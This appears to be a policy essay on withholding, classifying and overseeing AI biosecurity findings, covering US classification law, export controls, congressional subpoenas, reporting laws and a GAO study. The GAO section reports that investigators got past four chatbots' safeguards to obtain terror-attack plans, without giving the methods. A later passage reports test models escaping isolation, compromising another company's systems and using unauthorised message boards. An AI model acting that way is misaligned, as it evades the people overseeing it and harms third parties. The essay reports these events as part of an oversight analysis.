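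The non-disclosure terms matter for the same reason. They should allow an approved researcher who discovers that the original result is wrong to say so publicly. If researchers can read the evidence but cannot publicly contradict the conclusion, the scheme would support further research but would not produce an attestation.

Microsoft's launch account contains no figures for requests or refusals, so it is hard to tell how strict the committee is. Some of the same researchers used the arrangement again for a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which also keeps its supplementary data private and sends requests to IBBIS. This shows that researchers are still willing to deposit sensitive material, but it provides little evidence of how easily anyone else can obtain it.

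### When should the secrecy end?

Microsoft says the scheme includes "provisions" for declassification "when risks subside". That is reasonable, but somebody has to decide when it has happened.

US classification rules rely heavily on dates. Officials can choose an event instead of a date to end the secrecy, but historical records become public automatically at 25 years unless an agency has an exemption. This suits many intelligence secrets, because informants retire, governments fall and listening devices become obsolete. The automatic date also means the agency has to justify any further secrecy.

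Biological hazards don't change so predictably over time. A software fix can end one within a year, while cheaper equipment makes another worse. A rule for withheld findings therefore has to account for how the danger is likely to change as well as how serious it is now.

The table shows what such a rule would need to track.

| What to track | A reason to release | A reason to keep withholding |
|---|---|---|
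| Defences | A new treatment or software fix works | An existing defence stops working |
| Other publications | Someone else has published the same result | Someone has published the other pieces of the puzzle |
| Skills and cost | The work turns out to need skills that very few people have | The necessary techniques become cheap or easy to learn |
| Other AI models | A freely available model already gives the same information | New models can fill in the steps that the information leaves out |
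| Need | Doctors or researchers urgently require it | Defenders can manage without it |

The last row can change overnight. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could be misused with AI, and having governments reassess the restrictions regularly. In response, the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that this might have restricted much of the early research data on the virus. An annual review would be far too slow in the first weeks of a pandemic.

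The release of a more capable model would be a natural time to review withheld AI findings, because it can change both their danger and the value of keeping them secret. Expertise that was rare when a transcript was withheld might be widely available a year later. If freely available models can already produce the same answer, withholding the transcript mostly prevents critics from checking the developer's work.

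A workable rule might require the developer to record why it withheld each item, what event would justify releasing it, and when it will next be reviewed. An automatic review would prevent the company from forgetting the item, whereas automatic release after a fixed period would be reckless for the most dangerous material. Someone outside the company should take part in the reviews, because a developer, like some agencies if they were allowed, could otherwise renew its own secrets indefinitely.

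### The price of keeping quiet

Informal secrecy can lead people to repeat work that others have already abandoned as dangerous. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers reported unexpectedly making a mouse virus that could defeat vaccination. The Australian government thought publication was safer partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Stories also circulated of researchers who had quietly thrown away their virus stocks after a worrying result. Discarding the stocks may have been responsible, but a colleague who never heard about the result could have made the same mistake.

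Secrecy also makes bad assumptions harder to correct. The belief that no antitoxin would work against the new toxin lasted longer because few people could test it. AI biosecurity researchers might likewise base safeguards or policy recommendations on a supposed route to a weapon that an expert would quickly dismiss. They can't easily ask for criticism if describing the route is considered dangerous.

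Without written rules, people also tend to say too little. A scientist may face lasting blame for publishing something harmful, but will probably never hear about the work they prevented by withholding something useful. Newcomers who can't learn why a topic is off limits are likely to copy the most cautious person they know. Over time, the group may avoid subjects that were never dangerous, and outsiders who can't follow its reasoning have good reason to distrust its recommendations.

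The case for tolerating some of this is still strong. Researchers can't take back a result they wrongly published, but they can later publish one they wrongly withheld, although in an emergency the delay may cause deaths. Underestimating a hazard also has larger consequences than overestimating it, so Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution. They add that although obscurity is an unreliable defence, drawing attention to a danger may be worse.

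Informal withholding is also fast. Microsoft's researchers could start working with synthesis companies without waiting for an official to classify the problem or clear everyone involved. Their secrecy had an obvious purpose and would naturally end once a fix was distributed. Those ten months of secrecy probably did much less harm than early publication could have done.

Secrecy about the information an AI model can provide is harder to justify on the same grounds, because a developer can withhold its evidence for years with no fix expected. The longer the developer withholds it, the more important it is that someone else can test the claim.

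## Can the government classify a private company's findings?

A biological finding that a developer withholds belongs to the developer. The US government usually can't classify it, however dangerous it is, because classification also depends on who owns the information.

Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, sets four conditions for classifying information. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must fall into one of eight permitted categories, which include weapons of mass destruction. The official must be able to describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from disclosure. Many results about AI and biological weapons would meet these three conditions. The fourth is that the information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it.

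An official who learns that a company's model has found a new route to a weapon therefore can't simply stamp the company's report "Secret".

### Four ways to get the same result

Suppose a test shows that beginners complete twice as many steps correctly with a model's help. Whether an official can classify that result depends on who ran the test and for whom. The tester might be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models.

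| How the result arises | Can an official classify it? | What stays outside classification |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the test for itself | No, unless the result draws on classified information the company already had | Normally everything |
| The company runs the test under a government contract | Yes, because the company produced it for the government | Tests the company runs for itself |
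| CAISI tests the company's model | Yes, because a government body produced it | The company's own results |
| The company runs the test for itself and later gives an agency the report | Probably not, though the agency can classify its own analysis | The company's report |

A government contract gives officials the most control. Under the eCFR's *Classification*, the federal rule for contractors who handle secrets, the agency specifies which parts of the work need protection, and the contractor has to comply. A contractor who disagrees can challenge the agency in writing and eventually appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Even under a contract, a result doesn't become secret unless an official describes the damage that disclosure would do.

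The exception for private tests matters to any developer that also does classified work. If such a company finds something alarming in its own test and believes the result should be classified, it has to protect the result and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The agency can classify the result only if the result incorporates classified information that the company had already received and also meets the ownership condition. A developer could therefore have to protect its finding as if it were classified for a month before learning that it is free to publish.

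If officials classified a CAISI result and told the company the score, any company document that repeated the score would be classified too. The company could still post the same conclusion online if it reached it through a separate test that used no government information, because the classification rules would treat the two conclusions differently based on where they came from.

Possessing a copy of a company's report does not seem to be enough to give an agency legal "control" of the information, though a court might read the term more broadly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines control as the authority of the agency that "originates information" to regulate access to it, and here the company originated the information. NASA makes a similar distinction for research proposals it turns down. Under *Proprietary information*, a NASA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, staff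 may conclude that a proposal would deserve classification if it were under government jurisdiction. NASA then tells the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified while another agency gives an advisory opinion.

### The nuclear exception

Information can be Restricted Data whether or not the government owns it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. A physicist working alone at home could therefore produce Restricted Data, which is why people often call this information "born secret".

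According to *Can information generated by private entities*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department then has to announce the decision in the Federal Register, though the notice can leave out the details. The department's broader criteria, in the eCFR, include whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help terrorists and whether publication would benefit the public. Officials can't classify new information if they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

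The government tried to enforce this kind of secrecy against a magazine in 1979. *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information was already public. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the manuscript's technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

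Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, temporarily blocked publication of the technical passages. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build the bomb sooner. Anthropic says something similar about Mythos 5 and expert teams.

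Warren's main argument was that if he wrongly stopped the article, the error could be corrected later, but a nuclear war could not be undone. He also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971. Those documents were years old, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute applied.

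Before ruling, Warren offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives, to go through the disputed passages. The parties did not agree, and he issued the injunction the same day.

The injunction did not last. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another paper published a letter revealing the secret, the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal on October 1, and the article appeared in November. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government can suppress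 information that a private citizen has worked out independently.

### Does biology have an equivalent?

The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that other technologies would cause the same conflict, giving the example of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. It warned that research might one day reveal a means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public urgently needed to discuss.

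Nearly fifty years later, biology still appears to have no equivalent of Restricted Data. The contractor rules treat privately generated nuclear information separately and do not mention biology. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information about biological weapons, but only if the information meets the ownership condition. The order also forbids them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

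Congress could create a biological category, but it would be hard to define. Knowledge that would help an attacker modify a virus may also help a vaccine researcher, whereas designing a nuclear weapon usually has little in common with running a hospital. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, quoted in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), says there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data pose meaningful risks. Lawmakers who defined the category now would be guessing, and a broad definition could make much ordinary medical knowledge secret.

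Such a law would also raise a First Amendment problem. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying private AI research would be a classic prior restraint and therefore presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think courts would probably protect a company's research too, though perhaps less strongly than a university's.

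Warren wrote that the danger in *Progressive* justified an injunction even without a statute. A government lawyer trying to suppress a biological finding today would cite that remark. But it comes from a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, in a case the government later abandoned.

His reasoning also suggests where a court might draw the line. He saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. A court might say the same about a transcript in which a model solves the hardest problem in making a weapon. The government would probably find it much harder to prove that disclosing the number of people in a trial or the size of the effect would cause irreparable harm.

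In practice, the First Amendment may not come up often, because it protects people who want to publish, and a developer that withholds its evidence does not want to. The protection would matter more to a developer that later decided to publish, or to an outsider who discovered the same thing.

### Other ways to keep a private finding secret

The government has other tools that don't depend on owning the information. One is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions when discussing restrictions on research. The act lets officials order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security, even if the government had no part in the invention. This could apply to a company that tried to patent a hazardous biological design. But a company can test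 a model without applying for a patent, and the act doesn't cover results that the company keeps private.

Contracts are more flexible. An agency can demand secrecy as a condition of paying for a test, or ask for access to the evidence before it buys a product. But a contract binds only the parties who sign it, and a developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the work.

Export controls are the strongest substitute because they apply without a company's agreement. They can restrict sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The legal definition of technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so detailed technical instructions might qualify, but a test score almost certainly would not. The rules generally exempt published information, so they are better suited to stopping a private transfer than a public announcement.

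In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged US export law in court on free speech grounds. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project, and the government required a licence. A federal district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. Mark and Scher note that the dispute never produced a binding precedent, so the constitutional status of software remains unsettled.

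### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a new use of export controls by the government. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

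Cybersecurity concerns reportedly prompted the directive. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access capabilities for finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the whole directive on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

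The legal basis was shaky in at least two respects. Mayer Brown's lawyers write that Commerce had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code. Commerce also treated online access to a model as an export, although it had said for years in advisory opinions that remote use of software generally was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

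An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Anthropic had disabled the models as soon as the letter arrived, long before a court could rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not required to.

The government could therefore take two leading models offline worldwide without classifying anything or first getting a judge's approval. This gives it a great deal of power over a product but is less useful for dealing with a withheld finding. Restricting access to Mythos 5 did not help outsiders check Anthropic's claims about it, and requiring a licence for the model did not by itself make Anthropic's test results secret.

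Export controls could even make checking harder. Suppose a developer invited a British virologist to review its biological evidence at its California office. The developer might need an export licence first if the evidence included controlled technology or the review required using a controlled model. The best reviewers for a biological finding may well be foreign, so requiring a licence could exclude some of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

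### A classified test for AI models

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asks companies for early access to their models. The order avoids the ownership problem by having the government produce the evidence itself.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the early access applies only to those models. Developers can ask for this decision while a model is in development. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

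The benchmark and the framework were due on August 1. CBS News found that the framework is confidential, so the public can't read the terms on which companies take part.

Journalists have disagreed about how voluntary this is. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, even though the rest of the system is optional. That is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test without the company's permission. But the order doesn't force developers to hand over unreleased models, so a company that refuses to cooperate may avoid scrutiny until after the release.

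Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the decision to classify the benchmark. There is a reasonable case for keeping the questions secret, as with biological tests, and some might also reveal vulnerabilities. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend. If outsiders can't see how capable a model has to be before the NSA calls it "covered", the public can learn very little from whether a model has that label.

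The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Officials could build a biological version in the same way, since the government would produce both the test and the results. Because the framework is confidential, outsiders would struggle to find out whether testers had already added biological questions to it.

### What Congress and the public gain or lose

Classifying a biological finding would subject it to rules that don't apply to a company's own secrets. An official has to give a reason for the secrecy and normally say when it will end. Officials can't legally classify information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. People with authorised access can challenge the decision and ask for an impartial review. Congress also has secure rooms, cleared staff and long experience with classified documents, whereas a developer decides who sees its private files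 and on what terms.

These protections are weaker than they sound, because the executive branch mostly enforces them against itself. The order gives nobody a right to sue. The executive branch also decides who has a need to know, so an agency with a stake in a finding could influence which experts examine it. That might be worse than the present arrangement if the agency wanted to promote the company's product or had already told the public it was safe.

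Partial classification could also mislead people. If CAISI got an alarming result and officials classified it, while the developer published a reassuring result from its own test, the public would see only the reassuring one. Both organisations might be acting legally and in good faith. Someone with access to both results would need permission to say that the published one was unrepresentative.

Under nuclear secrecy rules, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on the technical accuracy of suspected nuclear secrets that appear in public. This is sensible because a correction could show an adversary which version is true. But if Congress copied that rule into a biological secrecy law, a cleared scientist might not be allowed to say that a newspaper had exaggerated what a model did.

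## Can Congress make an AI developer show its evidence?

Private ownership limits what officials can classify but does little to restrict Congress's power to demand evidence. A congressional committee can order a company to hand over documents and send staff to testify, and in some respects a company has fewer ways to refuse than the CIA does. But the intelligence committees seldom need such orders, because the law requires the intelligence agencies to report to them. No federal law requires AI developers to report to Congress in a similar way.

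### What a subpoena can reach

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. The Constitution doesn't mention congressional subpoenas, but the Supreme Court upheld them in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating why the Justice Department had failed to prosecute corruption under Attorney General Harry Daugherty. It summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, and asked for some of its records. When Mally didn't appear, a Senate officer arrested him. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that Congress can't legislate well without information, and that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete".

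Congress can demand evidence only on subjects it could pass a law about. That would be easy to show for AI and biological weapons, since members have already introduced bills that cover them.

A committee's questions must also relate to its inquiry. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to tell the House Un-American Activities Committee which of his former associates had been Communists. The committee had not made clear why it needed the names, and the Court said Congress has no power to expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. A demand for every message Anthropic's biologists had ever sent might fail this requirement, but a demand for the plans, scoring rubric and expert opinions behind the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 would probably meet it.

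A company usually can't get a judge to block the subpoena in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed an anti-war group's records from its bank. The Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, prevented judges from blocking the subpoena. A company can still refuse to comply and make its arguments when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. It might lose that chance if the committee subpoenaed someone else who had the documents, such as a contractor that ran the biological trials.

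The Court was more protective in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), after House committees subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. It told the lower courts to consider whether Congress really needed the president's papers, whether it had asked for more than necessary, and how much the subpoenas would burden him. The Court required this because Congress and the president run rival branches of government. An AI developer could cite the opinion's general remarks about legislative purpose, but it would struggle to claim the extra protection.

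### What happens when a company refuses

Congress has three ways to respond to a refusal. It can arrest the witness itself, as it did with Mally Daugherty, but it has not done so since the 1930s. It can vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who may seek up to a year in jail. Or it can ask a court to order compliance.

Prosecution depends on the executive branch. The Justice Department has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information under a presidential claim of executive privilege, the president's right to keep some government deliberations and secrets from Congress. An AI executive has no such protection, although a prosecutor might still be slow to pursue a company the administration had promoted.

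The Senate can avoid the prosecutor by suing in the federal court in Washington under 28 U.S.C. 1365. A witness who defies the court's order risks fines or jail until they comply. The statute excludes federal officials asserting a governmental privilege with the executive branch's approval. The Senate can therefore use it against the head of an AI company, but not against a CIA director making such a claim. The House has no equivalent statute and has to rely on more general law when it sues.

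The Senate used this power against the classified-advertising site Backpage, which it was investigating over sex trafficking. A subcommittee subpoenaed the company's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, in October 2015. He refused to hand over many of the documents, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to sue him. A judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena. An AI developer that held out that long might already have replaced the model in question.

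No general rule exempts trade secrets from a congressional subpoena. In a 1978 dispute over Exxon's files, a federal appeals court said that judges must presume committees will use such material responsibly. Committees often negotiate anyway, for example by agreeing to read sensitive papers without taking copies. Companies have good reason to ask for this, because the Speech or Debate Clause would normally prevent them from suing a senator who read their secrets aloud at a hearing.

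A developer with a hazardous biological file could make a better argument for similar terms. It could say that a committee with no biologists and no secure storage should not keep a copy. That is a reason to arrange a safe viewing, not a legal right to refuse. Other privileges don't help much. The privilege against self-incrimination, for example, protects an employee who is asked to testify but doesn't protect a corporation.

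The executive branch can try to stop a company from giving Congress evidence even when the company is willing. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters about the FBI's warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, arguing that releasing the letters would endanger national security. The appeals court twice declined to rule entirely for either side and pushed the two branches to compromise. The same thing could happen if a committee asked a developer for test results that CAISI had produced and officials had classified. The White House could assert executive privilege, even though the company would have none.

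### What the intelligence committees get without asking

Sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the US Code require the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees informed without waiting for a subpoena. Section 3091 requires the president to ensure that the committees are "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. Section 3092 puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence activities. They must report significant failures without being asked and supply whatever else the committees request. They can take account of the need to protect especially sensitive sources and methods.

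The third section covers covert action, where the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The president must approve each operation in writing and report it to the committees, but may limit the report to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

The phrase "fully and currently informed" came from nuclear policy. Congress used it in 1946 when it required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of both houses informed.

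Such a duty doesn't guarantee honesty. President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986, and his administration didn't tell the committees for about ten months, relying on loose wording about when it had to inform them. Congress tightened the law in 1991. Agencies also have practical reasons to cooperate, because the committees authorise their budgets every year and the Senate confirms their leaders.

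Congress does not fund Anthropic or approve its chief executive. It can threaten a company with legislation, hostile hearings or the loss of government contracts. These threats are real, but they are much less precise than control over an annual budget, and a company that expects Congress to remain deadlocked may not worry much about them.

A more basic problem is that a committee has to know what to ask for before it can issue a subpoena. Suppose a developer's model produced an alarming result in a biological test, and the developer shelved the model without telling anyone. No committee would know there was a file to request. The CIA's director, by contrast, would have to report a comparable intelligence failure.

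This matters less once a developer has announced its conclusion, which by definition it has done with a withheld finding. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 lists the exercises, the number of participants and much of what is missing, so a committee could use it to draft a fairly precise subpoena. A subpoena is therefore a good way to check an announced conclusion about one model, but a poor way to find results the developer never mentioned or to notice that the published exercises were more reassuring than the unpublished ones.

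### What Congress got in 2026

Congress mostly relied on cooperation in 2026. Anews, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff in April, and that these were among the companies' first to lawmakers about the cyber threats posed by their new models. At the time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public because of the damage it could do by exploiting security flaws.

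A committee aide called the sessions "proactive engagement". The companies came early, while the decisions about release were still recent, but a company that volunteers a briefing can generally choose what to leave out. Staff could tell members what the companies had said, but had no standing right to examine the underlying files.

In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the models had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that on September 9 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a six-page letter asking for documents by October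 1. The letter contained 16 detailed questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the main model involved. He also pointed out that the outside researchers could not query this model, although it had taken part in 95% of the attack activity. Their review mainly covered one week in July, though agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and it did not establish when OpenAI found out.

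OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that House members had already asked for internal incident logs by August 24, but OpenAI supplied only some of them, and did so a week late. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the dates are easy to check. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release.

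Hawley's criticism is partly fair because OpenAI controlled the access, although METR said it took no payment for the work. But Hawley relied heavily on that review when he wrote his questions. Without it, he would have known much less about the redactions, the role of the internal model, and the events outside the researchers' week.

A senator's letter has no legal force by itself, so OpenAI could miss Hawley's deadline without being in contempt. He would need a subpoena to compel a response. The break-in involved another company that could complain about it, but a worrying biological result inside a developer's own laboratory would have no such victim, so Congress could have much more trouble learning of it.

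### The GAO's covert tests

Congress can also test a product without asking the company for anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots this way in spring 2026 and published the results on November 18. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. The test scenarios involved explosives and the electrical grid, not biology.

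GAO normally examines government agencies. Its covert testing team, set up in 2005, looked for weaknesses in executive agencies' controls, as GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) explained to a House committee. The new tests applied the same approach to private products, without the developers' knowledge.

According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO picked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using survey and web traffic data. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about an explosive attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators posed as ordinary users and, when a chatbot refused, used common techniques to get around its safeguards. They assembled plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

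All four chatbots resisted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. Within 12 hours, each had also produced information that could help an attacker, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that one of the explosive devices would work, according to *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). But one set of maps put roads in the wrong place, and another plan overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the target, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO called the plans largely viable but did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

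These alarming results show that a persistent user could get past the safeguards on four leading products. One company told GAO that about a third of its model's answers were harmless, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something safer. Walsh replied in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the investigators had still got what they wanted. He is right that a safeguard can refuse most requests and still fail, because an attacker can keep trying.

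The tests provide much less evidence about uplift. Anthropic objected that GAO had no group trying to do the same work without AI, so it could not measure how much the chatbots helped. GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Yet GAO wrote in its summary that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The figure of hours comes from the tests, but GAO did not measure how long the same work takes without AI. Such a claim needs an independent check as much as a developer's does.

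GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the results captured a single point in time, and that nobody should use them to rank the four products.

The other companies raised different points:

- OpenAI argued that GAO had not always separated what ChatGPT contributed from what investigators added. It replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported generally more refusals and safer answers, but GAO did not verify this.
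- Google said the tests used earlier models and that it had since improved its safeguards.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which it treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones. It also said it had strengthened its protections.

The company replies are useful mainly because GAO let the developers answer in the report, so readers can see which objections GAO accepted.

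GAO withheld its prompts, its bypass techniques and the name of the chatbot that produced each detailed result, because publishing the methods could help others repeat the attacks. Walsh said GAO had debated whether to release the work at all. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". Anthropic had a conclusion without the evidence needed to test it, as the public usually does when reading a system card.

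The great advantage of covert testing is that the company can't prepare for it. But GAO could test only products it could buy. It could not have opened an account for Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, or read the results of Anthropic's human trials. GAO has a statutory right to agency records, but generally has no comparable right to a private company's files unless a contract or a specific law provides one.

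Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI. She also wants stricter safety testing. As chair she will be much better placed to seek subpoenas, but her requests will still depend on what her staff already know.

### Laws that make reporting routine

Several laws and bills are meant to solve this by requiring developers to report at set times or after set events. They differ most in who receives the information.

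| Law or bill | Who receives it | What they receive, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months; safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
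| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Serious incidents without undue delay; documents and access to models on request | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department under secretary | Internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours; outside assessments at least every six months | Proposed; referred to a House committee |
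| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Code, training data and model weights on request | Proposed in 2025 |

Illinois's SB 315, like the California and New York laws, covers frontier AI safety. The FRONTIER Act would replace all three states' rules with federal ones, according to the office of one of its sponsors, quoted by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

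None of these measures sends information mainly to a congressional committee. California's emergency office can pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission has the strongest right of access now in force. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission official may therefore have a clearer right to examine an American developer's evidence than a senator without a subpoena.

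The Biometric Update article *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the toughest of the American proposals. The bill, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban a developer from releasing a model above a certain size unless it took part in a federal testing programme. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would run the tests, so it could compare its own evidence with the company's. The department would also use the test results to write a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which it would give to Congress and update every year.

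The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on private inspectors. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving help, of a kind not publicly available, with a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The act places greater duties on larger developers.

A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year. The auditor would see unredacted documents and talk to staff, but would mainly check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. The company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies, which would suit a hazardous biological file.

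A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, a harder question than whether the company had followed them. It would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not revise it first. The report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and ask to see the supporting evidence.

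So the under secretary would receive information regularly and could ask for more, which is quite close to how the intelligence committees deal with agencies. Congress would get much less. From 2028 it would receive a yearly report on safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. It would learn more only if the commerce secretary issued an emergency order restricting a model. The secretary would then have three days to send the order and the reasons for it, with a classified annex if necessary, to four committees, which do not include either intelligence committee.

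Another gap is that the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply to a test showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The deadline covers only a "critical safety incident", which the bill defines as stolen or altered model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by a model. California's definition is similar. The test result could still reach the under secretary through a quarterly summary, a verifier's report or the report the developer must publish when it releases the model. But a developer that got such a result just after submitting a quarterly summary might have no duty to report it for nearly three months.

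The bill excludes risks from information that anyone can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, which could also leave some findings uncovered. According to GAO's summary, the information in its tests wasn't new, and the danger lay in how quickly the chatbots put it together. A developer might argue that its model had only organised published biology papers, even if the result was far more useful than the papers. That argument's success may depend on whether a regulator sees the organising as "assistance" or merely as information.

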